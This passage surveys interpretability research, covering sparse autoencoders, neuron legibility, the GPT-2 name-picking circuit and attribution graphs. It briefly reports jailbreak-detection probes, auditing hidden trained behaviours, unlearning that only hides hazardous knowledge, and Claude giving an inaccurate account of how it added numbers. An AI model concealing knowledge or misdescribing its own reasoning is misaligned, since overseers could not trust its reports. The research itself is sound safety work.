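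A related fault, absorption, results directly from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the list includes a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". Both should be active for "lion", but the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by adding the L direction to the lion feature and leaving the general feature off. The general feature then appears to detect words that start with L but stays off for some of them for no apparent reason, so its description would mislead anyone who relied on it.

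One answer is that concepts come in hierarchies, so several levels of detail can be correct at once. Matryoshka autoencoders build this in by requiring the first part of the feature list to reconstruct the activations reasonably well on its own, which makes specific features less likely to absorb general ones. In a March 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought this had made substantial progress against absorption, though they were otherwise pessimistic about sparse autoencoders.

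The reconstruction is also never exact, and the loss causes part of the error. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the penalty is 0.2 per unit of activation, the autoencoder chooses the activation $z$ that minimises $(1-z)^2+0.2z$, which is $z=0.9$. It therefore underestimates the feature by 10 per cent even when it has learned the feature's direction exactly. TopK autoencoders avoid this, but they leave out any feature that is not among the $k$ strongest.

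The part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can contain important information. Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, using either the model's original activations or the autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The probes that used reconstructions did significantly worse on unfamiliar kinds of request. Smith and colleagues also argue that many goals, such as debugging a strange failure, need only a decent approximation. That seems right for debugging, but a safety inspector has no reason to expect a rare and dangerous behaviour to lie in the part that the autoencoder captured.

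### Days of the week

Sparse autoencoders treat a feature as a single direction, whereas the networks that learned modular addition put numbers on circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found similar circles in language models. They grouped autoencoder features with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Plots for other groups showed the same pattern for months and for the years of the twentieth century.

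They count such a shape as one feature if no rotation can split it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude are therefore two features if they vary independently. A circle is one feature because a point's horizontal position constrains its vertical position. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the view that the models use these circles for arithmetic with days and months.

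Steering with single directions causes problems when features are arranged in a circle. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, adding Tuesday's direction to Monday's activation gives a point at an angle halfway between the two days but 1.8 units from the centre, well outside the circle.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how autoencoders represent curved shapes in general. An autoencoder can use a few features that span the space containing the curve, or many features that each cover a short stretch of it. In practice, the result is a muddled mixture of the two. They argue that this could explain why features differ between seeds, why steering with one feature is often brittle, and why some features seem meaningless on their own. The argument fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding of shared regions,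 though nobody has shown how much of the instability comes from curves. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of features that tend to activate together or to exclude one another.

They also moved activations smoothly from one day to the next and saw the model's output probabilities change smoothly, which suggests that the points in between mean something. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this. When they moved an early-layer activation in Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at a steady rate, the activations in later layers moved in steps, changing little near each day and quickly between days. When they did the same near the output, the change was smoother, which may be why it looked continuous in earlier experiments.

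Engels and colleagues reported that mentioning an early or late time of day shifted the activation towards the previous or next day. Gupta and colleagues also found these shifts, but measured them at no more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, whereas pushing it off the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. Tens of thousands of weekday mentions in ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between the days either.

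The seven days are arranged in a circle, but the model seems to treat them as seven separate states. This is a fairly good result for sparse autoencoders, because a list with one entry per day would capture most of what the model distinguishes, although it would leave out the days' order. Weekdays are an unusually favourable case for separate states, because there are only seven and each has its own word, so temperature or age might well be different.

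### Tests on practical tasks

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders helped with a task that was useful in its own right. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested the probes on others.

A simple linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used one autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fit them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly found no way of combining autoencoders with standard methods that consistently beat the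 standard methods alone.

Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts in the model rather than a basic one, in which case a probe would have an advantage even over a perfect list of features. A probe also needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, while an autoencoder needs none, so the fairer test is whether an autoencoder finds things that nobody thought to look for. In the same project, an autoencoder revealed that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a probe could have exploited. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports comparable results from simpler tools for this kind of discovery. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that research, says that some future kind of autoencoder might do better.

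The DeepMind team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders in 2025 but kept them as one tool among several. People now use them mainly for exploration. Bhalla and colleagues mention work that used them to debug deployed models. They also mention a 2026 study that used one to identify candidate biomarkers in a model trained on epigenetic data. A different random seed might have given a different list, but that hardly matters because biologists can check each candidate against patients' samples. Researchers also use a related tool, the transcoder, to trace circuits.

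## Whether single neurons have readable meanings

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had largely given up on reading neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had given up too soon. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had earlier helped persuade the field that neurons were unreadable. Two studies published in November supported parts of his case.

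If he is right, researchers already have a list of parts to study, the network's neurons. They don't have to choose its length, and it doesn't change with an autoencoder's random seed.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others made it a famous example of one neuron responding to unrelated things. The same paper described a car detector that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stores "car" across neurons that also detect other things, and later neurons recover it.

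Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In its study of a one-layer transformer, Anthropic (2023) cited the cat-and-car neuron as a reason to stop treating neurons as the natural units. A rater also scored the interpretability of the transformer's own neurons on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about its meaning.

In the same year, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used one language model to explain the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL. By the project's most generous measure, about 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, were interpretable. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still described polysemantic neurons as widespread and proposed a team of AI agents to explain them.

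### The case that networks are already clean

Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that networks learn by one principle, generalization, which groups similar things together. Superposition would be a second principle, which groups unrelated things. The way a neuron groups things is a clue to what the network has learned only if it groups them by similarity rather than arbitrarily.

He starts with the old evidence, and now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. He also says that in the car circuit, no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. This is a good objection to the car example, because a combination that no later neuron reads isn't serving as storage. But superposition could still occur elsewhere, and the toy models of Elhage and colleagues show that training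 can produce it.

His alternative explanation for mixed neurons is *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that responds to one pattern extends to a related pattern, and then to others related to that one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two seemingly unrelated triggers.

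He also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that others had developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons became easily interpretable. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. For example, the small ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

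This is his best evidence, because superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated things in the same neuron, and these networks used broader categories instead. But an image classifier only has to sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. A language model has far more to represent, so it may have a greater need to use one neuron for several things.

For language models, he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

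A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Neurons in many current language models compute two weighted sums of their inputs, called the gate and the up value, and multiply them after passing the gate through a smooth function called SiLU:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the input from the residual stream, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two lists of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If the gate is 4, an up value of 3 gives an activation of about 11.8, and an up value of −3 gives about −11.8. If the gate is −4, either up value gives an activation of only about 0.2 in size. The neuron can therefore have large positive or large negative activations, and different inputs may trigger each.

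### When a shared description is a discovery

Any two things have something in common, so a determined reader can find a single description for almost any neuron. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that after thousands of hours with the model, he spotted the V shape in about five seconds. His speed might mean the pattern was obvious all along, or that such patterns are easy to invent.

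A description earns belief by predicting responses that nobody used in coming up with it. "Cat faces or car fronts" and "V shapes" agree about cats and cars but differ elsewhere:

| Picture | "Cat faces or car fronts" predicts | "V shapes" predicts | What the neuron does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of a pool table | No response | Response | Responds |
| Nose of a bullet train | No response | Response | Responds |
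| V-shaped flame | No response | Response | Responds |
| Snail's shell | No response | No response | Doesn't respond |

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that round shapes also push the neuron in the opposite direction. The V shape is therefore a real discovery, because the old description missed a class of responses and the new description is no longer than the old one.

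The V-shape description may still be incomplete. The 2020 description, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* repeats, also included cat legs, and these fit a V shape less well. The neuron also doesn't respond to a dobermann's face, though many people would call that pointed. If Cammarata predicted this before looking, the prediction is impressive, but if he decided afterwards that a dobermann's face isn't the right kind of V, he was adjusting the description to fit the result.

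On 30 October he revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Researchers could test whether the shape alone explains the response by showing the network plain drawings of Vs, and cat faces from angles that hide the V. If the drawings produce as strong a response as cats do, the shape is enough. If cats produce a stronger response, the neuron also carries information about cats, and "V shape" is an incomplete description of what it detects.

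Another of his examples, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, is a neuron in a frontier language model. He says it fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. He decoded the addresses and found "pr" words, and he reports the same of the Bengali once translated. The addresses are the stronger evidence because Base64 text can be decoded in only one way, while a translator might write "problem" or "difficulty" for the same Bengali word.

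The "do it yourself" neuron is a different case. Its history explains why its triggers belong together, and Cammarata can check that history by watching the neuron develop during training. But you couldn't predict "do it yourself" from "iy", so the neuron needs a description with at least two parts. A long enough chain of short steps can connect almost anything. Recursive generalization is therefore a good answer to the claim that networks group things *arbitrarily*, but a weaker answer to the claim that neurons have several meanings.

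Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made much the same complaint. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Cammarata concedes that a neuron can have two or three meanings, but thinks they share the neuron because the network treats them as similar. In his view, polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

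### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

Readers quickly compared the old figure of 1.7 per cent with the new one of 90 per cent, and some OpenAI employees called the essay historic. Mowshowitz pointed out that the two figures measure different things. The 1.7 per cent is the share of GPT-2 XL's neurons that passed a test of machine-written explanations, while the 90 per cent is the share of poles in a much newer model that seem to have one main function.

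Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the score. If one pole of a neuron responds to French verbs and the other to baseball, the audit can count two poles with one job each, though the neuron has two jobs. If 90 per cent of poles have a single job, and a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect, only 81 per cent of neurons have a single job at each pole.

A fairer comparison uses the old model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, judged about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons to have just one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so the whole increase must come from better tools and a different standard of success, but we can't tell from the figures how much comes from each.

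Cammarata acknowledges that his count depends on whether weak activations matter and on how closely related two topics must be to count as one. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tools also made some neurons seem to have a second meaning. One tool showed only the text before each word, which hid the fact that the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word. He kept a percentage in the essay because early readers felt lost without one, but he warns against reading it as a precise measurement.

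Other reactions were less clear. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who listed Leo Gao among interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely "fine". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied with a sceptical parable.

### What the companion study measured

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning its MLP layers consist of many separate blocks and only a few process each token. Cammarata is one of the study's five authors.

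They first checked how much the model relies on weak activations. Each time the model ran, they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in these blocks, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. This shows that the model gets most of its performance from strongly firing neurons. It doesn't show that most neurons are dispensable, because a neuron that is weak on one word may be strong on the next. The neurons' influence came mainly from activations above the 97th percentile at the positive end or below the 3rd at the negative end.

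Tigges and colleagues call the effect modest. Under the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a model with about 31 per cent fewer parameters has a 2.9 per cent higher loss. The comparison is rough because that law describes much older models, but it suggests that the weak activations together improve the model's predictions.

A neuron's strong activations could still be meaningless to people. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. This removes one reason to prefer autoencoders, but sparsity measures how few parts are active, not whether anyone can say what they do.

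Tigges and colleagues therefore asked what each neuron is for. They traced which earlier neurons drive it on a given text and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This partly answers Nanda's objection, because the method groups cases by the network's connections rather than by a person's sense of what is related. The researchers still have to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode.

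One neuron in the study responds mainly to Colorado but, in rare cases, to tornadoes. A reader might connect the two through weather, since Colorado has tornadoes, or through spelling, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". The weather explanation predicts a response to hailstorms and the spelling explanation predicts a response to "desperado", so an experiment could decide between them or reject both.

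Finding that a neuron has few modes would also be weak evidence that it is meaningful if an arbitrary direction in activation space had just as few. This is a real concern, because Heap and colleagues found readable features even in random networks. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as baselines to test for this, and they conclude that neurons are meaningful units of computation.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first, a judge model used the description to tell passages where the neuron fired from random text, and it was right 95 per cent of the time. This test is fairly easy, because even a description as vague as "legal language" separates most contracts from random text. That accuracy is also less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, a judge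 that is wrong 5 per cent of the time will wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it flags correctly.

In the second, harder test, the judge used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token where it fires strongly, and the researchers replaced the real values in the model with the predicted ones. This undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The description therefore contains most of the information that the rest of the model uses from the neuron's strong activations. It leaves out about a quarter, and such errors could add up if descriptions replaced many neurons at once.

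In the third, an AI used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons. But a text that triggers a neuron can't show everything else that might trigger it.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, but they claim that the firings that matter most serve a few functions, which a short description can cover. This claim is more modest than saying that neurons are "already clean", and the evidence for it is better.

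### What a neuron adds

A neuron may have many triggers and still do only one thing. Whatever sets it off, an MLP neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and output list $w_i$, the layer as a whole adds

$$\sum_i a_i w_i$$

The input changes a neuron's activation $a_i$ but never its weights $w_i$. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, independently of Goodfire's study, and their examples come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

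One neuron in layer 28 of the model fires for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its triggers make it look like a typical polysemantic neuron, and an earlier automated description of them doesn't mention John. But in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Its activation is negative, so it adds $-w$, and a researcher who looked only at positive activations would miss this effect.

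Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which shows the words that an internal state disposes the model to say. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron might still add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, who developed the lens, describe the concepts it finds as a small part of the model's processing, so a neuron may have effects that the lens doesn't show.

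Next they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Earlier research had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, which would mean researchers had to interpret each layer separately.

Shone and Dunlap also looked for the neurons behind particular facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented related concepts. For the Gospel question, one might expect neurons for the Bible, apostles and the name John. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable. That is encouraging, but reading a fact's neurons one by one doesn't show how they combine to produce the answer.

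Other research gives a less tidy picture. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split the neurons of the same Llama model into simpler directions without running it on any text. They scored every word in the model's vocabulary against a neuron's weights and measured the scores' kurtosis, which is high when a few scores are extreme and the rest are close to zero. For scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ that average zero, it is

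$$\frac{\frac1n\sum s_i^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum s_i^2\right)^2}$$

Kurtosis is 1 if half the scores are 1 and half are −1, and about 100 if one word in 100 has a large score and the others have almost none. Neurons with one coherent meaning tend to have high kurtosis, so Avrahamy and colleagues rotated the weights to make it as high as possible and called the resulting directions vocabulary channels. The method is useful only if neurons contain more than one channel to separate. But the channels within a neuron might be closely related, such as those for a word and its synonyms, and Cammarata would expect to find channels like that.

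Whether single neurons in image networks have readable meanings seems to depend on the network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet's neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like the original InceptionV1, lacks the improvements that made later networks legible. His view of modern networks could then still be right, but legibility would be a result of good design rather than a property of neural networks in general.

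### Neurons in combination

Nanda's other worry would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. As Hindustan Times paraphrases him, researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

Checking combinations of neurons is a serious problem because there are so many of them. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when researchers pushed each of its 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down. In about 4 per cent of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. Another model sorted the replies, and no human has checked its labels. The experiment took nearly 1.9 million replies, counting repeats. Qwen3-8B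 has about 98 billion pairs of neurons, and researchers could push each pair in four ways.

Researchers wouldn't have to test every pair of neurons if they knew which ones interact. Cammarata compares the task to a crossword, in which each answer narrows down the ones that cross it. Whether this approach works depends on how many interactions are strong, which researchers can't learn from good descriptions of single neurons.

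Descriptions may also depend on the texts they come from, and one that works on ordinary text may fail in unexpected situations, including ones outside the training data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's research but recalled that the field began partly to anticipate behaviour in such situations. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models whose architecture is secret.

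Neurons are already useful, even though our understanding is incomplete. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen by what activates them and what they output were mostly better at detecting harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model.

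Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying the neurons helped them see how it was hidden. Someone who tested only the models' answers could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

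## Circuits in language models

To explain a model's answer, researchers need to know what each neuron or feature does and which ones pass information to which others. They can draw the model's computation as a graph, in which each node is something the model computes and each arrow shows one node feeding into another. A circuit is a small part of that graph that accounts for a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues let the nodes be either components, such as attention heads, or features. Arora and colleagues also require a circuit to be sparse, meaning that it uses few of the graph's nodes and arrows.

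A feature is at most one node of a circuit. A ranking of the most important components isn't a circuit either, because it doesn't show which components affect which others. Suppose switching off either of two attention heads stops a model from closing a bracket. The first head might find the open bracket and pass its position to the second, or each head might separately supply half of the evidence for the answer. The ranking is the same in both cases, but changing the first head affects what the second does only if the second relies on the position it passes.

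Some circuits explain how a model performs a whole task, which researchers define by a set of prompts. Others explain its answer to a single prompt.

### How GPT-2 picks a name

The best-known circuit for a whole task comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scored the right name ("Mary" in this example) above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's score was 3.56 higher on average, which makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong one because probability grows exponentially with the score.

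Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. They paired each sentence with one that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, and therefore no right answer. They patched one head's activation from the second sentence into the first, but only along chosen routes through the network. This technique, path patching, separates a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads. The heads whose patching changed the gap most were the last step of the circuit. They then looked for the heads that influenced those, and continued back towards the names.

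The researchers also worked out what each group of heads does. Three "name mover" heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers simulated each head attending only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The circuit outputs "Mary" because the name movers attend to that name. Four earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more. They get the position from heads that act at the second "John" and detect that the name has appeared before.

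The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including some that push *against* the right answer, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the gap kept 87 per cent of its size. This was their test of faithfulness. (They left the MLP layers alone.)

Their test of completeness was harder. If the circuit $C$ contains everything that the model $M$ uses for the task, then removing any group of heads $K$ should harm both equally, so this difference should be small:

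$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

Here $F$ is the average gap between the two names' scores. The difference was small when the researchers removed heads at random or removed a whole group. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original gap, which showed that the circuit was incomplete.

The researchers had already seen one reason why completeness is difficult. When they removed all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the answer matched the model's gap even more closely than the full circuit did, though the researchers could more easily show that it was incomplete. A faithfulness score can therefore improve when researchers leave out real parts, and more than one circuit can pass the test.

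The circuit led to a correct prediction about the model's errors. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the last clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened 0.4 per cent of the time.

The main account has lasted. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a benchmark and describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads much as the original study did. The backup heads turned out to be an example of a more general phenomenon, which researchers now call the hydra effect. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Thomas McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation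 in models trained without it. Barez and colleagues list the hydra effect among the reasons finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour.

The role of the MLP layers was the largest gap in the original study. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all of those after the first left the model unable to do the task.

The circuit is now so well known that it makes a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system may remember the circuit instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of it by GPT-5 that gets most of the components' roles right. The description wrongly credits the study to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as directly lowering the wrong name's score, when they actually redirect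 attention.

### Tracing a single answer

An attention head is a coarse unit, since the same head may do different jobs on different texts. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. These graphs trace a model's answer to one prompt through features. The researchers built each graph in five steps.

First, they replaced the model's MLP layers with a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of features, whereas a transcoder uses only a few active features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the basic version, which has one transcoder per layer, with an encoder and decoder of the same form as a sparse autoencoder's. Because the features replace the layer's neurons, researchers can trace an influence through the layer without interpreting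 those neurons.

Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs, because a single feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

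The replacement is only approximate. In a smaller 18-layer model, the version with the best transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on half of the prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest ones.

Second, the researchers corrected the replacement model so that it gave exactly the original output on the prompt they were studying. They added whatever the transcoder had missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also froze attention, so that every head attended to the same positions as in the original run, and froze the rescaling inside each layer.

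Third, they traced the influences. With attention frozen, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source $s$, $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target $t$, and $h_t$ is the target's total input. If a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2. If the Texas feature's total input is 5, the Dallas feature contributes 40 per cent of it.

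Fourth, they pruned the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removed nine-tenths of the nodes, and the share of the behaviour that the graph explained fell by about a fifth. They then grouped similar features by hand.

The last step was to intervene on the original model, because the graph describes only its replacement. The researchers suppressed or strengthened a group of features and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that some of these predictions can't fail, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

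### Dallas, a rabbit and 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

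The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento. Swapping in places that weren't US states sometimes worked too, but it took a stronger intervention.

The rhyme about the carrot and the rabbit shows the model planning ahead. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme. Changing these features altered the final word only when the researchers changed them at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped the model choose the word "like" earlier in the line, to set up the comparison with a rabbit.

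When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the next line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem about boxes of books, the model wrote of stories that "make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder failed to detect some plans or the model doesn't always make them.

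The model uses two main routes to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other computes its last digit, 5. The only number that fits both is 95. The second route depends on a feature that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table.

The model needs such features as an intermediate step because no feature can detect "the total is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The weighted sums for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs have 1 and 2 in the first position and 3 and 4 in the second. A feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose totals aren't 5.

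Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. When they suppressed the features for 9, it answered 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92.

When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9, but the graph contains no carry, and the explanation left out the estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

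The addition feature for 6 + 9 also responds in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* began around 1960, so adding a volume's number to 1959 gives its year. For volume 36 the year is 1995, which the feature helps the model predict. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

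Freezing attention probably causes the most serious omission. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph shows that the model got "Sally" from the earlier mention but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes many of their graphs essentially useless. Such a graph would also miss the central step of the GPT-2 circuit, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

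Error nodes can also hide the interesting part of a computation. When the researchers scrambled the letters of a request for malware, the model refused it, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the origin of the refusal.

The graphs normally show only active features, although an inactive one may be just as important. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar people switch them off. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher would need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

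The remaining features can be too specific. The researchers found twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. They had to group features by hand to describe what the prompts had in common.

Finally, the replacement may compute its answer differently from the model. When the researchers made the same change to both, the effects one layer later were fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but the strength of any claim about the model depends on the interventions that support it.

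Anthropic has released tools for making these graphs, and researchers have used the tools on small open models from Google and Meta. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Circuits made of neurons

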